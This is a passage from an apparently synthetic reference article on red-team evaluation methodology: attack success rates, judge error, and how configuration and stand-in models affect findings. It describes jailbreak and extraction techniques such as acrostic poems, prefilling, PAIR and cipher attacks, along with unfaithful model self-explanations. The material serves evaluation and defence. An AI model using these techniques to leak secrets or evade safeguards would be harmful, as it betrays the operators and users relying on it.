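# Faithfulness of red-teaming frameworks to the models they test

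## How a red-teaming framework produces a finding

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In artificial intelligence, testers send a model inputs that might make it misbehave and record whether it does. They look for many kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that the model reads during a task. A red-teaming framework is software that automates most of this work by sending the attacks, collecting and scoring the replies, and reporting the failures.

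Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers traditionally wanted examples of weaknesses, but now increasingly want numbers so that they can compare different models, or the same model before and after a fix. Either kind of result may be true of the model, or it may be a by-product of the attack, the test set-up or the scoring. Telling which requires knowing how the result was produced.

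### From goal to report

In a hypothetical example, an online bookshop runs a chat assistant built on a language model. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, contains a staff discount code and an instruction to keep it from customers. The bookshop wants to know whether a customer could get the assistant to reveal the code.

The bookshop tests a target, which is the model together with its configuration. The configuration is everything besides the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that shapes a reply. It includes the system prompt, the chat template that marks who is speaking, the sampling settings that control how random the choice of words is, the length limit, and any filters or tools. If the bookshop rewrites the system prompt, it has a different target, even though the model is the same.

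The test starts from a goal, such as "obtain the staff discount code". An attacker, which can be a person, a program or another model, turns the goal into an input. Suppose the attacker poses as a new employee whose till has frozen while a customer waits. The target replies that it cannot share the staff discount code and suggests asking the manager. This reply goes to a judge, which can be a person, a rule such as a list of phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with written instructions. The judge is meant to apply the success criterion, where "success" means success for the attacker. The bookshop has in mind that the target fails if its reply discloses the code, and the judge decides that this reply does not.

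The attacker tries again and asks for a short poem whose lines begin with the characters of the code. The target writes the poem, and the judge flags it. A flag is the judge's verdict, and it can be wrong. A judge that only searched for the words "staff discount code" would have flagged the polite refusal and missed the poem.

After some number of attempts, the framework adds up the flags for all the goals and produces a report. Each failure in the report is a finding, which may rest on one flag or many. Whether a finding is faithful to the model depends on four conditions: origin, criterion, recurrence and attribution.

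Frameworks differ a good deal in where the inputs come from:

- A fixed prompt set is a list of inputs, the same for every target.
- Adaptive search changes the input in response to earlier results. In PAIR, one of the attacks examined in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attacker model keeps refining a prompt using the target's replies and a judge's scores.
- An auditing agent, such as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, improvises a long conversation from a short instruction before a judge model scores the transcript.

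The bookshop could report that the assistant gave away the code when asked for a poem, or that it gave away the code in 8 percent of attempts, but the two claims need different evidence.

The poem supports a claim about what the target can do. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". It requires a check that the reply came from the target and meets the criterion, and earlier unsuccessful attempts do not weaken it, however many there were. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this in terms of odds. If a procedure yields a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced failure can multiply the odds that the model is capable of the output by as much as 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 10 percent and 100 when it is 1 percent. A run with no failures barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, because a model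 capable of the output would probably have passed too.

The 8 percent is a claim about frequency, so the evaluator has to give the number of independent trials and explain what counts as one. Trials are easy to miscount when the attacker is adaptive. According to Kaur, a tester who sends a hundred inputs, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has run one trial, not a hundred. Repeating the trial means starting the whole campaign again with a new operator or random seed and nothing carried over. A rate also depends on the choice of goals and on how often the judge errs.

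### Attack success rate

These reports usually give an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, but the denominator varies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form in which a goal counts as a success if at least one of the replies to it passes the judge, so the ASR is "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". *DREAM* (2025), a framework for red teaming AI agents, instead divides successful attacks by all attempted attacks.

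Suppose the bookshop is choosing between two versions of its assistant. It tries five goals ten times each, which gives fifty replies per version.

| Goal | Version A: flags in 10 attempts | Version B: flags in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discount code | 1 | 10 |
| Another customer's address | 1 | 0 |
| Text of the system prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Refund outside the rules | 1 | 0 |
| Price paid to a supplier | 0 | 0 |
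| **ASR per attempt** | 5 of 50 = 10% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| **ASR per goal** | 4 of 5 = 80% | 1 of 5 = 20% |

Version A has an ASR of 10 percent per attempt or 80 percent per goal on the same replies. The choice also decides which version looks safer, because B's ASR is twice A's per attempt but a quarter of A's per goal. Both counts are legitimate. The count per goal is more relevant when the concern is a persistent attacker who can try many times, and the count per attempt when it is the share of hostile messages that get through. Readers cannot tell which count an ASR uses unless the evaluator says so.

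The gap between the two counts grows with the number of tries. If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1 percent, the chance over 90 attempts is about 60 percent, though each attempt is no more effective. They add that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks, or for goals that differ in difficulty.

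Real figures depart from the formula. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for attacks on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in a prompt injection benchmark. Starting from 0.2 percent, the formula would predict about 3.0 percent within 15 attempts. A shortfall like this is expected if successes are concentrated in a few easy scenarios, as they are for Version B in the table. Whatever the cause, the rate for the same model on the same benchmark is ten times as high within 15 attempts as for one.

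A mismatch of this kind can invalidate a published comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for an established rival, both against Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues had drawn 392 replies to each harmful request for their own attack, across 49 sampling settings, and scored the best of them, but had scored only one reply per request for the rival. A request that succeeds only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates do not show which attack is better.

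Readers sometimes cannot convert a rate per prompt into a rate per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal. It sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2 percent, but not the rate per response, which Kaur considers closer to what users experience. Developers can report both rates without further testing, as Anthropic did in its later card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to VentureBeat, the company had testers attack a browser agent ten times in each of 129 web environments, and it published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did.

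A very large test has the same ambiguity. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, which is a success rate of about 3 percent when counted by attempt but 100 percent when counted by model, because every model failed at least once.

### How many of the flags are real

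So far the judge has made no mistakes. Real judges do, and four quantities describe what follows from their mistakes.

- The **base rate** is the share of all replies that are true failures.
- **Recall** is the share of true failures that the judge flags.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are true failures.

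Someone who reads a report sees only the flagged replies, so how far they should trust a flag depends on precision, the share of flags that are true failures. Precision can be surprisingly low. Suppose a framework collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 are true failures, and uses a judge with a recall of 85 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. The judge flags 17 of the 20 failures, but it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless replies. Only 17 of the 115 flags are true failures, so precision is about 15 percent.

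Even a fairly accurate judge can produce more false flags than true ones. This one gives the right verdict on 899 of the 1,000 replies, so its developer could fairly advertise an accuracy of 90 percent, although a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 980. The false flags outnumber the true ones because harmless replies outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the harmless replies produces more flags than catching most of the failures. If half of the 1,000 replies were failures, the same judge would produce 425 true flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89 percent. Precision therefore depends on both the judge and the set of replies, and an evaluator who measured it on a balanced test set cannot assume the same figure for a model that rarely fails.

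The errors also feed into the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected value for the simple case of one reply per goal:

expected ASR = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

With the numbers above, the measured ASR is 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98, or 11.5 percent, when the target truly fails 2 percent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. Here that gives 1.7 percent, or the 17 true flags out of 1,000 replies. The correction removes the false flags but cannot restore the 3 failures that the judge missed. To estimate those, someone has to read replies that the judge passed, and there are usually far too many. For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only replies that a judge had already flagged.

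Some tools in use may perform worse than the invented numbers suggest. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a framework that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out on inspection to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase back. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching judges shipped with most such frameworks have a recall of roughly 90 percent and a false positive rate of roughly 30 percent on modern models. At a base rate of 5 percent, precision is then about 14 percent, so about six in every seven reported jailbreaks are false. These figures are rough and will vary by target, but precision would stay low unless the false positive rate were much lower.

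Many people act on these reports. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists red teaming by outside experts among the evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and it includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators' input contributes to the decision to launch. Kaur writes that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight, and VentureBeat calls the cards the only first-party evidence that buyers have on prompt injection. After a false finding, a developer spends engineering time on a weakness that does not exist and perhaps delays a release. An institute that publishes one loses credibility, a regulator may hold back a product without cause, and a buyer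 may turn down the safer of two systems. Kaur's method for setting a standard of evidence weighs the harm of releasing an unsafe model against the harm of a needless delay, and in one example a regulator puts the ratio at a hundred to one. At that ratio, it makes sense to accept many false alarms if someone checks them before anyone acts. In the example of 1,000 replies, that means reading 115 transcripts to find 17 failures.

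## What it means for a finding to be faithful to the model

Reading those 115 transcripts shows which replies are real failures, but a finding can still mislead in other ways. The bookshop's tester may have attacked last month's version of the assistant by mistake, or the poem that gave away the code may never appear again.

### The four conditions

A finding pairs one or more flagged replies with a claim about the target. It is faithful to the model if it meets all four of these conditions:

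- **Origin.** The target named in the report, in the configuration stated there, produced the reply.
- **Criterion.** The reply meets the stated success criterion, whatever verdict the judge gave.
- **Recurrence.** The failure happens again, at about the reported rate, when someone repeats the test.
- **Attribution.** The failure shows what the evaluator claims about the model, and not merely what the scenario dictated.

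This division into four is the reference's own arrangement, built on published measurement theory.

The bookshop's poem could fail any one of the conditions and pass the rest. It fails origin if the tester had connected to a development copy whose system prompt lacked the instruction to keep the code secret. It fails criterion if the model made up the code that the lines spell out. It fails recurrence if the evaluator writes that the assistant gives away the code whenever a customer asks for a poem, but a hundred more requests reveal it only twice. It fails attribution if the tester had told the assistant in the system prompt to work the staff code into every poem, because the assistant was then doing what its operator asked, and the poem is no evidence that it is careless with secrets.

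The conditions apply to the claim as well as the reply, so an evaluator can often fix an unfaithful finding by rewording it. For example, "the development copy gave away the code" and "two requests in a hundred produced the code" are both true. Rewording can't fix the finding about the invented code, because the model revealed no secret.

### Other meanings of faithfulness, and some neighbours

Researchers already use "faithfulness" in two other senses. One applies to answers based on a document. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), for example, calls an answer unfaithful if it departs from the source text supplied with the question.

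The other sense of faithfulness applies to a model's explanation of its own reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. The researchers showed a second model a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to the altered question, with and without the first model's explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the accuracy of predictions made without them and perfect accuracy. Some explanations were badly misleading. In one hypothetical dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it contradicted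 that explanation by swerving into the men.

A red-team finding can also depend on this kind of faithfulness. An evaluator might quote a model's stated reasoning to prove that the model meant to deceive. If that reasoning had little to do with the behaviour, the finding fails attribution, even though the model wrote the words.

Reliability, coverage, severity and realism are also easy to confuse with faithfulness. Reliability is consistency, so a judge that wrongly flags the same polite refusal every time is still reliable. Validity is a separate requirement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, calls a measurement valid when its scores accurately reflect the concept as defined. A reliable judge also can't show that a failure recurs by re-judging a stored reply, because the target itself has to fail again.

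Coverage is the share of the target's failures that the framework catches. Every finding in a report can be faithful while most failures go unreported. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for customer transaction agents had a recall of roughly 20 percent. If such a judge raised no false flags, a reported failure rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of about 50 percent. The paper offers that figure only as an illustration. It concludes more firmly that nobody can infer the true rate from a reported rate near zero when the judge misses so many failures.

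Severity is how much harm the failure would do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) points out that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. A leaked staff discount is less severe than a leaked home address, but a finding about it can be just as faithful.

Realism is how closely the test resembles the conditions in which the target will be used. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A contrived prompt can still yield a faithful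 finding if the evaluator claims only that the model failed on that prompt, but a broader claim may not be faithful. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a bare model may not work on the product built around it.

### Where the conditions sit in measurement theory

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. In 2001 the political scientists Adcock and Collier set out a framework for getting from a broad idea to a number, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it to generative AI. It has four levels, which for the bookshop might look like this:

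1. The background concept is a broad idea with many possible meanings, such as "the assistant keeps secrets".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "no reply lets a customer work out the current staff code".
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as a judge model with written instructions and a rule for adding up its flags.
4. The measurement is the result, such as one flag in ten attempts.

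Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument so that people can argue about each on its own. Whether half a code counts as a disclosure is a conceptual question, which the shop's manager can help settle without knowing anything about software. The operational questions include whether the judge can spot a code hidden in a poem. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the broad idea straight to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what the instrument measures.

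*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) reduces such tasks to measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The bookshop might measure how often replies to customers seeking a discount disclose a code.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the framework to jailbreaks. In their notation, a target L with configuration φ gives the reply R = L(P; φ) to an input P. The success criterion s(R; P) equals 1 if the reply truly is a failure and 0 if it is not. They call s an "oracle" because evaluators generally cannot consult it during a test. To learn about s, evaluators run a separate judge J(R; P), which equals 1 if the judge flags the reply. Where a company policy defines the failure, s is an expert's ruling on whether the reply breaks the policy.

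The criterion is one part of what they call a probabilistic threat model. The other parts are a distribution D of attack goals and a set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can afford. Together these determine the estimand α, the quantity that the evaluator wants to know. With one unaltered prompt and one reply per goal it is:

α = probability that s(L(P; φ); P) = 1, for P drawn from D

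The attack success rate, the average of J over the tested goals, is an estimate of α. It can differ from α because the tested goals are unrepresentative, because J differs from s, or by chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for meaningfully comparing two attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing. In their medical analogy, a treatment is not shown to be superior because its two-year survival rate beats the three-year rate under standard care, and a larger trial would not help. Measurement validity means that the rates accurately measure the estimands. In one of their examples, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each, yet the expected attack success rates are 46 percent and 60 percent. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76 percent of the first system's failures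 and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless replies, compared with 90 and 30 percent for the second.

A definition of failure can be precise without being useful. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that an evaluator could define failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". The evaluator could then measure failure perfectly without learning anything about safety.

The four conditions correspond to different parts of the framework:

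| Condition | In the notation | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | R is L(P; φ) for the L and φ named in the report | Running the test |
| Criterion | s(R; P) = 1, as well as J(R; P) = 1 | Turning the definition into a judge |
| Recurrence | α is close to the reported rate | Inferring the estimand from the estimate |
| Attribution | α reflects the concept in the evaluator's claim | Turning the concept into a definition and a test |

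Writing R = L(P; φ) assumes that the named target produced R, which makes origin easy to overlook. The configuration φ includes even small details such as the sampling temperature, which Chouldechova and colleagues varied in an experiment. To establish recurrence for a single input, an evaluator needs that input's own failure probability rather than an average over goals.

Attribution is close to what Wallach and colleagues call discriminant validity, which concerns whether a measurement picks up something other than its intended concept. Their example is a measure of text that demeans social groups, which might respond to any hostile text. Similarly, a test for malicious behaviour might only measure how willingly a model plays a role.

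The framework suits rates better than single examples, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. A single transcript has no attack success rate, but it still needs an origin and a criterion. Recurrence and attribution also matter if an evaluator claims more than that something happened once.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a framework flags the reply "I can't share the staff discount code." The target wrote it and would write it again, but the reply reveals no secret, so the finding fails the criterion condition. A reply can also be worded as a refusal and still reveal the code, as in "I can't tell customers that the code is SHELF20." *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) warns about judges that respond to a refusal sentence and ignore the content after it, and describes such a judge as "measuring politeness".

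A helpful reply can be mistaken for a successful attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of red-teaming services, describes a case in which an application called Letta Code returned diagnostic information that the service Promptfoo used to refine its request. The attack had made progress but had not succeeded, because success required a protected credential to appear in a reply that the attacker could see.

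Suppose a target gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. The finding is faithful if the evaluator reports it as that rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. The paper reports that many inputs, including jailbreaks that seem not to work, have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. A few reruns without a harmful reply therefore prove little. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred reruns will all come out clean 99 percent of the time. One failure in 10,000 tries also leaves the rate uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

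"Once in 10,000 tries" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model failed once when the tester sent it the same input 10,000 times, or that it fails every time on one of 10,000 different inputs. Anyone who has an input that always causes a failure can repeat the failure at will. Jones and colleagues measure the share of inputs that routinely cause failures separately from the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. At 1 in 10,000 per query, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 queries is about 63 percent. They also used tests of 900 inputs to forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value.

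In the next case, the model writes only part of the reply. Some interfaces let the caller supply the opening words, which is called prefilling, and a framework might open the reply with "Sure, the staff code is". If the model completes the sentence with the real code, the finding meets the origin condition as long as the evaluator lists the prefill in the configuration and judges only the words the model added. The finding does not meet the condition if the evaluator presents it as a failure of the bookshop's live assistant, because customers there can type only their own messages and can't prefill the reply.

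Prefilling can also affect a measurement less visibly. To estimate how readily a model gives instructions for making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues sometimes measured the probability of one key word, given the words leading up to it. This gives higher probabilities than scoring a whole answer, and they note that it assumes an adversary who can prefill replies.

In the last case, a user asks for a scene from a thriller, and the model writes a villain who threatens to poison a city. If the criterion is "the reply contains a violent threat", the reply meets it, and another request would probably produce another threat. Whether the finding can be attributed to the model depends on the exact claim. The scene supports "the model writes violent threats in fiction on request" but not "the model threatens people", because the user asked for a villain. If the villain recites a working recipe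 for the poison, however, the model has given out a recipe that works outside the story.

### The argument that one failure is enough

All this may look like needless fuss to anyone who thinks about security from the attacker's side. The blogger jeybird248, in *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, puts the point simply: an attacker needs to find one way through, and a defender has to block them all. One harmful reply then seems to settle the question. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

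1. The target produced the reply.
2. The reply is a real failure.
3. An attacker could get it, or something like it, again.
4. The failure reflects how the target behaves under conditions that an attacker could bring about.
5. One success is enough to do the harm.
6. Therefore the target is unsafe, however many other attacks failed.

The origin condition tests premise 1, criterion tests premise 2, recurrence tests premise 3 and attribution tests premise 4. Premise 5 is about severity, so a finding can be entirely faithful even if premise 5 is false. The argument is good when all five premises hold, but it cannot replace the conditions because it relies on them.

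Recurrence is the premise that people are most tempted to drop, but a leak found in a test needs it. Such a leak matters as a sign of what could happen to the live assistant, so it must have some chance of happening there. If a real customer got the code out of the live assistant, the bookshop would have to change it whether or not the trick ever worked again. For a test leak, a tiny chance of recurrence may be enough. Jones and colleagues write that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Whether an attacker could exploit a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries depends on whether they can make that many attempts unnoticed and recognise the one that worked. Recognising it is easier for a thief who can try a discount code at the checkout than for someone who cannot tell a working recipe from nonsense.

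Even a repeatable failure may be weak evidence about the model tested. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so the rate can change while the model stays the same. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A success then makes the odds that the model is unsafe nine times higher. If the attack instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, a success raises those odds by only about 6 percent.

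The argument is strongest for claims about what the target can do. One of Kaur's calculations shows how far off it can be for claims about frequency. In it, an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails on 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts, and sees one failure in 520 independent prompts. The higher rate would produce about five failures on average and the lower rate between two and three, so a single failure favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven.

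If "unsafe" in the conclusion means only that some attack works, it may apply to every system. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a proof by Vassilev, an expert in adversarial machine learning, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Knowing that a failing prompt exists would then not help anyone choose between two models. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt. A red team that finds one adds to the proof a particular input, the harm it causes and roughly how much work it took to find.

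### The screening argument

Another defence of automated frameworks is that judges' false flags matter little as long as people check what the judges flag. Doctors screen patients with a cheap test and follow up the positives with a better one. A framework can do the same, with people reading 115 transcripts instead of 1,000.

This is a good argument for a list of examples, provided that readers apply the stated criterion and judge for themselves. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, reports as a weakness that its human labellers could see the judge's verdict on their form, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. Reading the examples also fully tests only one of the four conditions. A transcript from the wrong version of the assistant can look just like one from the right version, and even an experienced reader cannot tell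 from a single reply how often it would recur.

The argument no longer holds when evaluators turn unconfirmed flags into rates. In the example of 1,000 replies, the attack success rate was 11.5 percent and the true failure rate was 2 percent. The published rate includes the false flags because nobody has removed them. False flags can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but came last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

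Statisticians have a fuller correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges. It amounts to solving the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate backwards:

corrected rate = (ASR − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the example's figures, this is (11.5 − 10) ÷ (85 − 10), or exactly 2 percent. It restores the three failures that the judge missed, which multiplying by precision does not do. But the evaluator has to know the judge's error rates very accurately. If the evaluator estimated the false positive rate at 8 percent instead of 10, the corrected rate would be about 4.5 percent. At 12 percent, it would be about −0.7 percent, which is impossible.

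In the study of recommendation systems, one dataset had only three labelled examples of the kind needed to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the dataset's four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge barely distinguishes failures from harmless replies. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a comparison with 48 labelled examples on each side. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it did not establish which side had the higher rate.

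More labels would narrow that interval, but screening produces labels only for the replies the judge flagged. Those are enough to estimate precision, but recall and the false positive rate also depend on the replies the judge passed. A small sample of passed replies may miss the real failures. In the example, the judge passed 885 replies, three of which were real failures, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 30 percent chance of including at least one.

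## Whether the output came from the system named in the report

An evaluator can correct all of the judge's mistakes and still report the failures of the wrong system. Suppose the bookshop's tester connects to the right model but forgets to send the system prompt. The model has no staff code to give away, so any code in its replies must be made up, and a refusal doesn't show whether the bookshop's assistant would protect the real code. Any finding about the assistant therefore fails the origin condition. The same problem can arise if the provider changes the system without telling anyone.

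### Settings of the target

A wrong chat template is harder to notice than a missing system prompt. Hosted services usually add the template's speaker markers automatically, but someone who downloads a model and runs it locally may have to add them. Without the markers, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. It may also answer a request it would otherwise have refused, because it learned to refuse in conversations that had the markers. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which both the system prompt and the chat template materially changed attack success rates.

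A length limit can cut off the harmful part of a reply, or a refusal that comes after a compliant opening. The limit may also affect how often the judge errs. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the HarmBench team's finding that measured success rates fall as the target's replies get longer, and they think it plausible that judges err at different rates on short and long replies.

Providers often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares several quantization methods on a set of harmful prompts. For Google's Gemma 7B, four methods changed the share of unsafe replies by less than one percentage point. A fifth made 99.8 percent of replies invalid, which cut the unsafe share from 6.9 percent to zero, so a tester who counted only unsafe replies would have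 ranked that version as the safest.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They used the same 100 harmful requests as Huang and colleagues, from a set called MaliciousInstruct, and the same 49 combinations of settings. The combinations varied temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is, and top-k and top-p, which limit the words it can choose from.

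Huang and colleagues drew eight replies to each request under each combination of settings. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49, or about 240,000 replies per model in total, to separate the effect of the settings from that of trying many times. They also tested temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, while the original study stopped at 1.0.

On the 13B model, a single reply succeeded about 20 percent of the time under every combination of settings except those with the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with higher temperatures and looser limits on word choice.

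A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20 percent whether each request gets one reply or 49. At a higher temperature, the first 20 requests might succeed 80 percent of the time and the other 80 might succeed 5 percent of the time. One reply per request still gives 20 percent, but with 49 replies about 94 requests in 100 succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same kind of spread at higher temperatures, where many requests became less likely to succeed while others moved from almost no chance to a small one.

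The settings do matter, since the single-reply rate rose more clearly with temperature on the 7B model. But most of temperature's apparent effect came from combining it with many tries. The researchers also sent the 7B model 160 plain requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. At a temperature of 2.0, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 replies. The best jailbreak in that comparison had scored 88 percent against the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added very little.

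A report should therefore give the temperature and the number of replies together. This applies even when a request omits the temperature, because the software fills in a default, which is 0.8 in Ollama, a program for running models locally. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each unaltered request at that setting, a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes.

### Settings of the attack

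A reader can rarely work out from an attack's name what the target received. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, found that its version of the DeepInception attack came within 0.4 percentage points of the original's success rate, but its version of ReNeLLM differed by 13.5 points. The rebuilt ReNeLLM used a fixed temperature of 0.5, while the original picked a new temperature for each call. The comparison does not establish that this difference caused the gap.

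Maple and colleagues argue that evaluators should report results over a range of attack settings, and they propose two measures:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

union coverage = share of prompts on which at least one version of the attack succeeds

A variant sensitivity near 0 means the best version is typical, and one near 1 means it is exceptional. The researchers tried two attacks on 100 HarmBench prompts. For PAIR, they combined three instructions for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of refinement. For bijection learning, which teaches the target a substitute alphabet and then sends the request in it, they varied how many letters the alphabet changed and how many examples the target saw.

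| Attack and target | Versions | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

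Even if attackers use whatever works best, the best rate doesn't count every prompt they could break. Maple and colleagues agree that it describes the strongest single version, but point out that different versions succeed on different prompts. A developer who fixed only the 69 prompts that the best version of PAIR broke on Mistral would leave another 19 open.

Both measures depend heavily on which versions the evaluator includes. Much of PAIR's variant sensitivity on Mistral comes from counting one-round and two-round attacks as versions. If only three-round attacks are counted, the mean is 59 percent and the sensitivity falls to about 0.14. Union coverage also grows with the number of tries, and the researchers did not check how many prompts the best version would break in nine runs.

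For bijection learning, the best rate on all three models came from a setting that, by the paper's definition, left all 26 letters unchanged, so the target received the request in plain English. Someone who quoted only "bijection learning, 81 percent" would wrongly attribute that success rate to a cipher.

### Stand-in models

Some attacks need access to the target's weights, which most commercial developers keep private. A tester without that access may build the attack on an open model and then send it to the target. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a transfer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which is built on the target itself. A transfer attack can produce a faithful finding because the reply being judged still comes from the target. The finding fails the origin condition if the tester attacks only the open model and reports its failures as the target's.

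Even an earlier model from the same developer can be a poor stand-in for a later one. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack called DSN succeeded on 86 percent of single tries against Llama 2 and 18 percent against Llama 3. Another, called Adaptive, succeeded on about 0.1 percent against Llama 2 and 85 percent against Llama 3. A tester who used Llama 2 in place of Llama 3 would have greatly overestimated the risk from DSN and almost entirely missed the risk from Adaptive.

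The opposite mistake is to compare a model that helped to build the attacks with models that did not. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) excludes such models from testing, but one was tested anyway, and the benchmark's makers noticed only after collecting the replies. They kept the result and calculated how much the overlap could matter. The attack that the model helped to build supplied about one eleventh of the replies. If all of those replies had been violations, removing them would lower an overall violation rate R by (1 − R)/10, which is 6 percentage points at a rate of 40 percent. The makers say that this change would not have affected the model's grade. For the next version, they plan to match models by checkpoint (the saved weights), because a service can offer the same weights under another name.

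### Versions that change and products that differ

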